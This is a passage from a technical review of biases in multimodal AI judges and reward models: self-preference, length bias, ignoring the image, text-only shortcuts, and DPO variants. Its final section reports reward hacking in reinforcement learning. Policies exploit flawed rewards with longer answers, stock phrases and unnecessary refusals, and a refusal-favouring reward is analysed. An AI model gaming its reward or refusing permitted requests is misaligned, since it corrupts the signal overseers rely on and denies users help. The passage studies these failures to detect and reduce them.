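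Repeating the judgment in shuffled order and taking a majority vote is less dependable. When Li, Wei and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to seven, GPT-4o's average accuracy across categories rose from 60.3% to 62.7%. But going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6, probably because both were right less than half the time on this benchmark. If votes were independent, a majority of five would raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 68%, but would lower a 40% accuracy to 32%. Real votes from the same model resemble each other, so the changes are smaller.

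Length was a bigger problem than position in the tests by Lee, Park and Im. They paired a response with a wordier version that meant the same thing, and some of the five judges strongly favored the wordier one. Accuracy benchmarks can miss this bias. In VL-RewardBench, the better response is shorter about as often as it is longer, so favoring length doesn't help a judge's score. But a judge can score well there and still favor length in other settings. Agreement with people doesn't rule out the bias either, since voters on VisionArena also favored long image descriptions.

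Li, Fan and colleagues found an extreme example in the social bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, where their linear layer scored 99.8% on the 2B version of Qwen3-VL and 18.7% on the 8B version. They traced the gap to response length, because longer responses tended to get higher scores with one model and lower scores with the other. The category lowered the 8B model's overall score to 65.9%, below the 2B model's 70.8%, even though the 8B model was more accurate on correctness, preference, knowledge, math and coding (65.8% on average, compared with 60.2%).

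### Do judges look at the image?

The main part of MM-JudgeBias concerns a fault that text-only judges cannot have, which is failing to consider the question, the image and the response together when judging an image description. Lee, Park and Im tested for it by removing or replacing one of the three at a time.

They drew images from 29 existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions that require the image, which people then checked. Three VLMs wrote the responses. The finished set has 1,804 samples, and 26 VLMs scored the responses from 1 to 10 before and after nine changes to the input. Five changes remove or contradict something essential, so the score should fall. If $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the new one, the measure for these is the share of the available points that the judge takes away, or zero if the score rises:

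$$\text{BD} = \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

The other four changes are irrelevant to quality, so the score should stay the same:

$$\text{BC} = 1 - \frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{\max(y - 1,\ 10 - y)}$$

If a judge gives a description 9 points, then 7 after a black picture replaces the photograph, BD is 2/8, or 0.25. The ideal value for both measures is 1.

| Change to the input | The score should | Average of all judges |
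|---|---|---|
| Black picture instead of the image | fall | 0.287 |
| Question deleted | fall | 0.317 |
| Black picture and no question | fall | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | fall | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | fall | 0.516 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | stay | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only task | stay | 0.905 |
| Image altered, content unchanged | stay | 0.835 |
| Words from the question printed on the image | stay | 0.874 |

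Judges almost always detected responses that did not fit the question, which requires only the text, but they were much worse at detecting responses that did not fit the image. When the image was entirely black, they deducted only 29% of the available points on average.

The differences between models are large:

| Judge | Black picture | Unrelated image | Black picture, no question | Average of all nine |
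|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 | 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.913 | 0.738 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.420 | 0.647 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.566 |

The averages overstate how well the judges did, because a judge that gave every response the same score would get 0 on the first five tests and 1 on the last four, for an average of 0.44. General ability does not predict the results well, since GPT-5.1 did worse than a small Qwen model. Training a model specifically to judge did not solve the problem either, and LLaVA-Critic-72B (0.628) did slightly worse than the 7B version. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored near the bottom, is one of the judges that the Qwen Team used to train Qwen3-VL. In that training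 it had a reference answer to compare open-ended responses with. MM-JudgeBias does not provide one, so these results may not carry over.

Some of the tests are open to objection, since a response such as "The clock reads 11:20" makes its question obvious and a small deduction for the missing question seems fair. A high score for a description of a black picture is harder to defend. Because a judge might have preferred to give no score, Lee, Park and Im also let three judges answer "N/A". The judges did so for 17%, 26% and 7% of the samples. On the samples they still scored, they deducted less for missing input than before. For Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the average deduction on those three tests fell from 0.377 to 0.176, presumably because it had abstained in many of the cases where it noticed the missing input. Discarding abstentions would therefore remove some bad labels but leave many others.

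Inflated scores can still produce correct rankings for preference training if the judge overrates both responses by the same amount. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when the responses differ only in whether the image supports them, and training against hallucination depends on that difference.

Persuasive wording can also mislead a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) argues this from tests that include newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

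### Do models overrate their own captions?

Lee, Park and Im found that judges tended to give their own responses higher scores. This could be self-preference, or those responses could be better than the other models' responses. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) introduces Philautia-Eval to separate the two explanations.

Twelve VLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three LLaVA models, each captioned 4,500 photographs. Each then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions as a reference and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores.

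Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives to captions by writer $i$. Some judges are more generous than others, so the first step subtracts each judge's mean score $\mu_j$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of that judge's scores. Some writers are better than others, so the second step does the same for each writer, using the mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of the results:

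$$z_{ij} = \frac{\Phi_{ij} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij} - m_i}{s_i}$$

The diagonal entries, where the judge and the writer are the same model, measure self-preference. A positive entry means that the model rates its own captions higher, relative to the other captions it judged, than the average judge does.

Here is an invented example with three models. Each cell gives the average score, the value after the first step and the value after the second.

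| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 0.70 → 1.22 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.71 → −1.41 |
| B | 0.80 → 0.00 → 0.71 | 0.60 → 0.00 → **0.71** | 0.50 → −1.41 → −1.41 |
| C | 0.70 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 0.50 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 0.80 → 0.71 → **1.41** |

Model A gives its own captions 0.90, the highest score in the table, but B also ranks A's captions first by the same margin, so the score probably reflects their quality. C gives its own captions 0.80, the same score it gives A's, although A and B both rank C's captions last. C's diagonal entry of 1.41 correctly shows this discrepancy.

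However, A and B also get positive entries, even though their scores are identical after the first step. C's lower scores for their captions pull down the average for each row, which makes A and B look biased in their own favor. The final numbers also don't show how large a bias is. If C had given its own captions 0.60 instead of 0.80, its entry would still be 1.41, because the second step puts small and large disagreements on the same scale.

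With twelve judges, one outlier matters less, and all twelve diagonal entries were positive both with and without reference captions. That would be unlikely unless the models generally tended to favor their own captions. With references, the lowest entries were 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.55 for GPT-4o, and the highest were 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The maximum possible with twelve judges is 3.32. Qwen's entry was low partly because LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen's captions exceptionally low. Without LLaVA-1.5, the entry was 0.93.

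A positive entry does not show why a model overrates its captions. Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favor text they consider highly probable, as their own text usually is. A model may also misread an image the same way when writing a caption and when scoring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, described pieces of wood as beehives, added a beekeeper who was not in the picture, and gave the caption a perfect score. Either explanation could account for that score. The method also uses the other judges as its standard, so a model would look biased if it was right about its own caption and the others were wrong.

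The captions in this test were one sentence long. Preference training often uses paragraphs, which leave more room for a recognizable style and for errors, so the amount of self-preference there could be quite different.

### Related models

The same data show some preference among related models. Among the four models built on Qwen language models, nine of the twelve entries for one model judging another were positive, and only one other possible set of four models had more. LLaVA-1.5 rated its successors LLaVA-NeXT (1.40) and LLaVA-OneVision (1.30) especially well. LLaVA-NeXT reused LLaVA-1.5's connector and some of its training data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model.

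Shared components and data are a plausible cause, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, and OpenAI has not disclosed enough about GPT-4o to explain why. This favoritism matters for AI feedback because developers often choose a larger model related to the policy as the annotator, as RLAIF-V did with two LLaVA models.

### What the remedies can do

Running every comparison in both orders doubles the number of judgments and addresses only position bias. Addressing other biases requires a different source of judgment or a different task for the judge.

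Combining several judges can reduce self-preference, but the result depends on which models are included. Koyama and colleagues built an ensemble, Pomms, by adding models one at a time and fitting their weights to human ratings of captions. The five-model version had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. It agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one caption dataset (56.4 compared with 56.1, on a correlation scale that goes up to 100) and less on another (59.0 compared with 61.5). A version with only GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B and Eagle2-9B had a self-preference score of 0.45 and agreed with people more than GPT-4o did on both datasets, so it may be the better choice. With only GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B, the ensemble's self-preference score was 1.31, higher than GPT-4o's.

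Chen, Huang and colleagues collected 414,000 preference pairs labeled by people or by AI and kept the 321,000 on which three large VLMs all agreed with the original label. This filter removes many mistakes, but not those shared by the original annotator and all three models. It also removes pairs on which a person noticed something the models missed.

Reference answers help with facts that the reference mentions, but their effect on self-preference was mixed. Adding human captions lowered the self-preference scores of GPT-4o (from 1.08 to 0.55) and DeepSeek-VL2 (from 2.00 to 1.33) but raised those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 1.84 to 2.64) and Molmo-7B (from 0.86 to 2.62). Some of the increases could come from the standardization, because the same overrating produces a higher score if references bring the other judges' ratings closer together.

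Breaking the judgment into steps can also help. When Lee, Park and Im told judges to examine the question, image and response separately before scoring, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's average rose from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645, but LLaVA-Critic-7B hardly improved. A good rubric improved accuracy more. Qwen2.5-VL-32B went from 43.3% to 66.8% on VL-RewardBench when it used Proxy-GRM's rubrics instead of its own. But Proxy-GRM writes its rubric after reading both responses, and its training rewards rubrics that lead another model to the right choice, so some of the gain may come from criteria that hint at the verdict.

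In RLAIF-V's claim checking, the judge never compares whole responses, so length and style should influence its verdict less. A judge related to the policy could still make the same visual mistake as the policy, and neither MM-JudgeBias nor Philautia-Eval tests claim checking.

### From biased labels to a biased model

A policy trained on a biased judge's labels may not inherit the bias. To test whether it does, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same pairs, with labels that differ only in that bias, and compare the results. Lee, Park and Im, and Koyama and colleagues, measured judgments but did not train a policy on them.

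Two comparisons from 2026 do train models on the judges' labels, but they change the whole judge instead of a single bias. Chen, Huang and colleagues used seven reward models to label responses for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and trained a copy with DPO on each set of labels. Every copy improved by a similar amount, with WildVision scores rising from 54.9 to between 67.1 and 68.3. The copy trained on labels from MM-RLHF-Reward, which had done no better than guessing on VL-RewardBench, reached 67.1. Either these benchmarks are insensitive to the judge's mistakes, or most of the improvement does not depend on labeling the difficult pairs correctly.

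As a control, Li, Fan and colleagues picked pairs at random for one round of DPO on a model's own captions. The share of captions with an invented object still fell from 44.6% to 41.2%, compared with 39.0% when their reward model chose the pairs. If labels contribute so little in a short round of training, a bias in them may be hard to detect afterwards, though it could still matter in longer training.

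There is better evidence that an extreme bias does damage. In the earlier experiment with VLFeedback, training on labels that always favored the longest response left the model less accurate than before. Li, Fan and colleagues saw a comparable effect when they trained one version of a reward model to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The pairs therefore differed in author, length and style as well as accuracy. This reward model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, and when choosing among a model's own captions, it consistently picked ones with more hallucinations.

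## Can a model do well in training without using the image?

Many AI judges barely lower their scores when a black image replaces the photograph. Preference training can also produce a reward model or policy that relies little on the image. If the better responses in a dataset share some habit of wording, a model can learn the wording instead of checking the image. Such a pattern is called a text-only shortcut, and it works as long as new responses follow it.

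### Reward models trained without images

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM. They trained a separate one on each of three datasets: VLFeedback, with ratings from GPT-4V; POVID, with planted errors; and RLHF-V, with human corrections. They then repeated the training without the images. The table gives accuracy in percent on new pairs from the same dataset:

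| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Reward models trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points on average. The text alone was almost enough to predict which response had the better label. Ordinary reward models, trained with images, lost 2.8 points when the images were removed at test time.

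The weakness became visible when Li, Wen and colleagues tested each ordinary model on the two datasets it had not trained on. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but 60.0% on VLFeedback and 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. The model trained on VLFeedback did best, with 89.5% on POVID and 69.0% on RLHF-V. Its larger dataset was not the reason, since cutting it from 79,000 instructions to 3,000 lowered the model's average on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

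Accuracy on unfamiliar data can fall for many reasons, such as new topics or different annotation rules. To find out how much the shortcuts matter, the researchers defined a measure called shortcut-failure degradation. They ran the text-only reward model on the unfamiliar pairs and split them into those it ranked correctly, where the shortcut still works, and those it got wrong, where the shortcut fails. The measure is the difference in the ordinary model's accuracy between the two groups:

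$$\text{SFD} = \text{Acc}_{\text{shortcut works}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shortcut fails}}$$

Suppose the text-only model ranks 600 of 1,000 unfamiliar pairs correctly. If the ordinary model gets 540 of those 600 right (90%) but 200 of the other 400 (50%), the measure is 40 points. Across the six combinations of training and test data, the actual values ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

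The measure probably overstates the reliance on wording somewhat, because pairs that a text-only model gets wrong may also be harder to judge with the image, and some may be mislabeled. Still, difficulty alone is unlikely to explain an average gap of nearly 40 points.

### What the shortcuts look like

Length is one obvious cue. The chosen response is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, so a preference for short answers learned from POVID would usually be wrong on RLHF-V. But when Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy, so they must have been using other cues too.

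In POVID, one of these cues comes from the planted errors, which often have nothing to do with the question. Suppose the question is what color a bus is, the original answer is "The bus is red," and the altered one is "The bus is blue, and a cyclist is waiting beside it." A reward model can reject the altered answer because nobody asked about a cyclist, without checking the image. To test this on one POVID question, the researchers slightly changed both responses. Neither the text-only model nor the ordinary one then scored the correct response higher.

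They doubt that developers can clean such patterns out of the data, because people may not notice them. They also suspect that wording is easier to learn than fine visual detail. Dividing each image into more sub-images made the ordinary models somewhat better on unfamiliar data, but raising the limit from 6 to 12 sub-images barely lowered the shortcut-failure measure.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

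Their remedy is to train a text-only twin alongside the main reward model. If the main model's loss on a pair is $L$ and the twin's is $L_t$, the pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

and the main model trains on $w \cdot L$. When the two models do equally well, the weight is 0.5. If the twin's loss is 1.2 and the main model's is 0.4, the image seems to be helping, and the weight rises to 0.75. If the twin's loss is 0.1 and the main model's is 0.4, the wording is enough to decide, and the weight falls to 0.2. A mislabeled pair tends to be hard for both models, so it doesn't get a high weight just because the twin fails. Developers discard the twin after training, so the finished reward model costs no more to run.

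This raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters also improved on unfamiliar data, by 6.4 and 6.8 points.

The new reward models were also better at picking the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B. Without selection, its answers scored 43.4 on MM-Vet. Selecting answers with the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selecting them with a reward model trained on the same data with the new weights raised it to 44.5.

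In *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026), the judge first writes down what each image shows, then lists the claims in each response, checks them against its notes, and only then gives scores. The notes are meant to capture visual details early, because VLMs pay less attention to the image as their output gets longer. With this prompt alone, an untrained Qwen3-VL model's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.1% on 500 comparisons that required visual reasoning, a difference of eight or nine pairs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could still write notes that are consistent with its verdict but not based on the image.

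### Why the DPO loss does not register whether the policy used the image

DPO has a similar weakness. Suppose the chosen response is now about seven times as likely as under the starting model, so the logarithm of the ratio is +2, and the rejected one is about 20 times less likely, with a logarithm of −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times (2 - (-3))\big) = -\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.47$$

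If a blank picture replaces the photograph and the two log-ratios stay at +2 and −3, the loss is still 0.47. The image appears in the formula as a condition, but the loss doesn't require the probabilities to depend on it. With these log-ratios, a policy that has learned to avoid a certain phrase regardless of the picture gets the same loss as one that uses the picture.

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They used ordinary DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs from the first version of VLFeedback, once with the images and once without. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the other or slightly better, so Bunny's small improvement from DPO apparently did not require the images. The researchers call this problem unconditional preference because the preference does not depend on the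 image. The test covered one small model and 96 benchmark questions, so it doesn't show that images never matter in DPO.

### Comparing two images instead of two responses

mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. One keeps the response fixed and changes the picture. If $I$ is the true image and $I'$ a damaged version of it, this term is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid I, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid I', x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid I', x)}\right)$$

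This loss compares the same response with two different images, so a preference for certain wording cannot lower it. In the example above, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 with either image, which gives a loss of 0.69. If its log-ratio were +2 with the photograph and −1 with the damaged version, the loss would be 0.55.

The other addition, an anchor, penalizes a fall in the probability of the chosen response, which ordinary DPO allows:

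$$L_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid I, x)} - \delta\right)$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0, so a log-ratio of +2 gives a loss of 0.60 and a log-ratio of −2 gives 0.80. The full loss is the unweighted sum of the DPO loss and the two new terms.

They tested each term by leaving it out:

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination | Descriptions with an invented object |
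|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO and image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects. mDPO improved both the score and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, while LLaVA-RLHF improved only the score. Experts judged mDPO's answers at least as good as DPO's on 89% of the questions.

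The choice of damaged image also matters. Wang and colleagues normally used a random crop of less than 20% of the original. When they used an unrelated image instead, 40.7% of descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 27.0% when they used the crop. An unrelated image is probably so easy to recognize as wrong that the model learns little from rejecting it.

Almost half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions with a false assumption about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On questions about attributes such as color, the score was 3.92 before training, 3.25 after DPO and 3.08 after mDPO. On AMBER, the model trained with mDPO mentioned 67.4% of the objects in the images, compared with 74.1% with DPO, so some of the reduction in hallucination may come from saying less. mDPO also improved LLaVA-1.5-7B, where 35.7% of descriptions contained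 invented objects, compared with 49.0% after DPO.

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, retested mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B. All three scores on POPE's yes/no questions stayed within 0.1 points of the model's scores without mDPO, and its LLaVA-Bench score fell from 64.1 to 59.0. These results suggest that mDPO has not improved the model's visual perception in general, though they don't contradict the improvement in descriptions.

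### Finding a better contrasting image

If the damaged image is always the rejected one, the policy can learn a new shortcut. It may become less likely to give any detailed answer when a picture looks cropped or artificial, without checking the answer against the picture. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) addresses this by giving each image its own correct response. Suppose one picture shows a kettle on a stove and the other shows the same kettle on a table. The stove picture is preferred for "The kettle is on the stove" and the table picture for "The kettle is on the table", so the policy can't do well by always rejecting the same picture.

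The second picture can come from several sources. Xing and colleagues search the training data for a similar photograph. They also remove key words from a good response and have the VLM fill the gaps using the similar photograph, which produces a plausible wrong response. V-DPO, another method from 2024, creates the second picture with an image generator.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object that retrieved and generated pictures usually also differ from the original in background and style, so a model can tell them apart while ignoring the detail that matters. They therefore edit the original. One model plans a small change, such as a different color for one object, an image editor makes it, and the response is changed as little as possible to match. Their dataset has 19,453 such edits, more than half of which change an attribute.

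They also raise a mathematical objection to comparisons like mDPO's. In ordinary DPO the term $Z$ cancels, but two different images have two different values of $Z$, and the exact formula would keep the remainder

$$\beta \log \frac{Z(I, x)}{Z(I', x)}$$

This remainder differs from one example to the next, and mDPO leaves it out. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) had made the same point a year earlier. Deng and colleagues propose putting both images into one prompt and telling the model which one to answer about. The two responses then share a prompt, so $Z$ cancels again. An extra loss helps the model apply what it learns to prompts with a single image, which is how people normally use it. Deng and colleagues report the best overall results on five benchmarks. Still, the objection concerns the derivation, and mDPO's results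 show that comparing images can help even when the mathematics is only approximate.

Image comparisons have since become a common addition to DPO. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) also compares the true image with no image. *OViP* (2025) uses the comparison in online training. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) applies it to safety, where a different image can change whether an answer to the same question is appropriate.

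### Rewards based on measured error

*PerPO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's comparison between responses but uses tasks in which wording gives few clues to the correct answer. In one task, the model must give the coordinates of a box around an object, and the reward is the overlap between its box and the correct one. In the other, it must copy the text on a page, and the reward depends on how many edits would turn its copy into the original. Both rewards can be computed without an annotator's opinion, but they require a known correct answer.

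The model answers each question 20 times, and the loss compares every two answers with different rewards. If $s_i$ is the measured reward of answer $i$ and $R_i$ is its log-ratio, as in DPO, the loss is

$$L_{\text{PerPO}} = -\sum_{s_i > s_j} w_{ij} \log \sigma\big(\beta(R_i - R_j)\big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(s_i - s_j)^\gamma}{\sum_{s_k > s_l} (s_k - s_l)^\gamma}$$

Pairs with a larger difference in reward get more weight. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the value that worked best, and three boxes with overlaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair of best and worst boxes gets a weight of 0.41 and the other two pairs get 0.29 each.

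One set of coordinates looks much like another, so the policy has to use the image to tell which is better. PerPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 49.3 to 59.6 on RefCOCOg, which tests whether models can locate objects from a description. DPO, using only the best and worst answers to each question, raised it to 55.1. Zhu and colleagues also tested the trained models without images and found that PerPO's results depended more on the image than DPO's did.

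The improvement did not always extend to open-ended answers. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers that contained a hallucination rose from 54% to 57% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but fell from 41% to 37% for the newer LLaVA-OneVision. Overlap and edit distance cannot score an ordinary description, so PerPO can improve descriptions only indirectly.

### Training on gray and black pictures

A model rewarded for matching known answers can improve on image-based problems even when the training images contain no useful information. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. In one version, they replaced every training image with a plain gray picture. They then tested the models with the real images. Training on real images raised accuracy from 17.5% to 41.3%, and training on gray pictures raised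 it to 30.0%, slightly more than half of the gain. For a 7B model, training on gray pictures produced 78% of the gain.

*SeePhys Pro* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in physics. Its benchmark has four versions of each problem, from one written entirely in text to one contained entirely in an image. Training Qwen3-VL-4B on real images raised its accuracy on the text version from 9.9% to 18.3% and on the image version from 6.4% to 10.8%. Training it on black images instead raised accuracy to 20.9% on the text version and 13.0% on the image version. The gap between the two versions grew from 3.5 points to 7.5 with real images and 7.9 with black ones, so neither kind of training specifically improved the reading of diagrams.

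The improvement came from the text of the problems. When Xiang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the training text, training on black pictures still raised scores by as much as 26.6 points on MathVerse, a benchmark of math problems with diagrams. When they deleted all of it, the gain was close to zero. Even incomplete text gives a model practice in choosing formulas and calculating, and answer options and standard problem types make some answers easier to guess.

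A model that learns to ignore visual input can also unlearn the habit. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) tracked this habit during training on video and varied the strength of an additional reward. Stronger rewards limited the habit. At an intermediate strength, the model first learned to ignore the video and later stopped ignoring it.

### When it is legitimate to rely on the text

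A reward model can detect some faults without the image, such as a response that contradicts itself, ignores the question or gets a sum wrong, and it should penalize these whatever the image shows. *Apertus 1.5* uses only text for its preference stage, and *BaseReward* found text-only preference data helpful for training multimodal reward models. Getting better at algebra also helps a policy solve real geometry problems, even if the policy was trained on gray images.

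A useful check is whether a response would still be wrong with a different picture. Adding 7 and 5 to get 13 is wrong whatever the picture shows, but whether a kitchen has a bowl of oranges depends on the picture, so a reward model that penalizes every mention of oranges has learned a shortcut. The irrelevant details in POVID are a borderline case. Leaving them out may well improve an answer, but the model was supposed to learn from the labels which answer was true.

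### How image-removal tests can mislead

High accuracy without images shows that a dataset can be solved from text, but it does not prove that a model given the images ignores them. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this argument for text models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. The paper took examples that a model could answer from one sentence alone, and changed the other sentence so that the correct answer changed too. Models trained on both sentences could still use the changed one, despite the shortcuts in their training data. By the same reasoning, the high text-only accuracy that Li, Wen and colleagues measured is weaker evidence against ordinary reward models than those models' failures on unfamiliar data.

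A dataset can still contain shortcuts even if a model scores poorly on it without images. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows that trivial patterns can be visible only in the full input. For example, if the better response always names the largest object in the picture, a text-only model will not find the pattern, but a VLM can learn it without checking anything else.

Removing images at test time does not show whether a model learned from images in training. Ye and colleagues trained a 3B model on gray pictures instead of real images, and it still lost almost all of its improvement when they removed the test images, because it already knew how to use images before that training.

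The result can also depend on which picture replaces the original. Kumar and colleagues gave an untrained judge either a blank picture or one from a different example. Its verdicts were less consistent when it saw the wrong picture than when it saw a blank one, because it described the wrong scene accurately and then found that the responses did not match. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), replacing the images with blank ones raised a trained model's accuracy on MathVista from 61.9% to 65.4%. This suggests that the model treats images partly as noise and that many of the questions can be answered without them.

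Lucky guesses distort these comparisons too. Without images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. Ye and colleagues corrected for guessing with

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with images and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. The corrected figures were 27% for BLINK and 66% for MathVerse, so the two benchmarks differ much more in their need for images than the raw figures suggest.

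A more direct test changes the picture so that the correct answer changes. Ye and colleagues drew pairs of plots with labeled points and asked the same question about both plots, such as what the x-coordinate of the lowest point is. In one pair, that point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the second. The model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both plots, so a model that ignores the picture and gives the same answer twice scores zero.

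They also used such plots for training. On plots with more points than any in the training data, a 7B model's accuracy at finding and reading the right point rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on gray pictures produced almost none of the improvement. In another version, they kept the images but added captions from which the model could work out the answer. The model still earned nearly the full reward in training, but when tested with the image alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the same amount of training without captions. Plots are much simpler than photographs, and Ye and colleagues leave natural images to future work.

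## What happens when reinforcement learning optimizes an imperfect reward?

During reinforcement learning, a policy can find a flaw in its reward by chance and learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. LLaVA-RLHF's policy learned to write longer answers that were no more accurate. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* by training VLMs on rewards with known flaws and having a much larger model judge whether the responses had really improved.

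### Three rewards for one task

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL in four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. In their main task, the model sees an image and a request, and should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. The requests come from existing safety benchmarks. Another model, Qwen3.5-397B, labeled each request as benign, risky or ambiguous and wrote a reference response. The researchers first applied supervised fine-tuning to each model, then trained it with GRPO on either 649 clear-cut requests or 906 requests that included ambiguous ones.

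The simplest reward, called outcome-only, ignores the image. A program searches the response for phrases such as "I cannot" and awards points according to the label:

| Request | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

These points favor refusal when the risk is uncertain. If a clear-cut request has a probability $p$ of being risky, refusing scores $3p - 1.5(1-p)$ on average, and answering scores the negative of that. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward when $p$ exceeds one third. Risky requests made up 36% of the clear-cut training set, so a policy that refused everything would have scored slightly higher than one that answered everything.

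The answer-aware reward scales these points down, stops favoring refusal of ambiguous requests, and adds credit for using the same words as the reference response. If $b$ is the new score for refusing or answering and $c$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, the reward is

$$r = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c}$$

plus small terms for length and repetition. A response that contains a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points from the second term. Answering a benign request earns only 0.5 from the first.

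The evidence-aware reward also checks visual details. For each training image, Qwen3.5-397B listed the visible objects, people and actions, about 19 entries on average. A response gains points for using words from the list and loses points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference.

### How the experiment counts hacks

The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, received the image, the request, the risk label, the reference and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was a hack. Under its instructions, generic answers, unnecessary refusals and stock phrases counted as hacks, but justified refusals of risky requests did not.

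The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of all responses that the judge calls hacks. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among only those responses that earn a higher reward than the fine-tuned model's response to the same request:

$$\text{RHR} = \frac{\text{hacks}}{\text{all responses}}, \qquad \text{NRFR} = \frac{\text{hacks among responses whose reward rose}}{\text{responses whose reward rose}}$$

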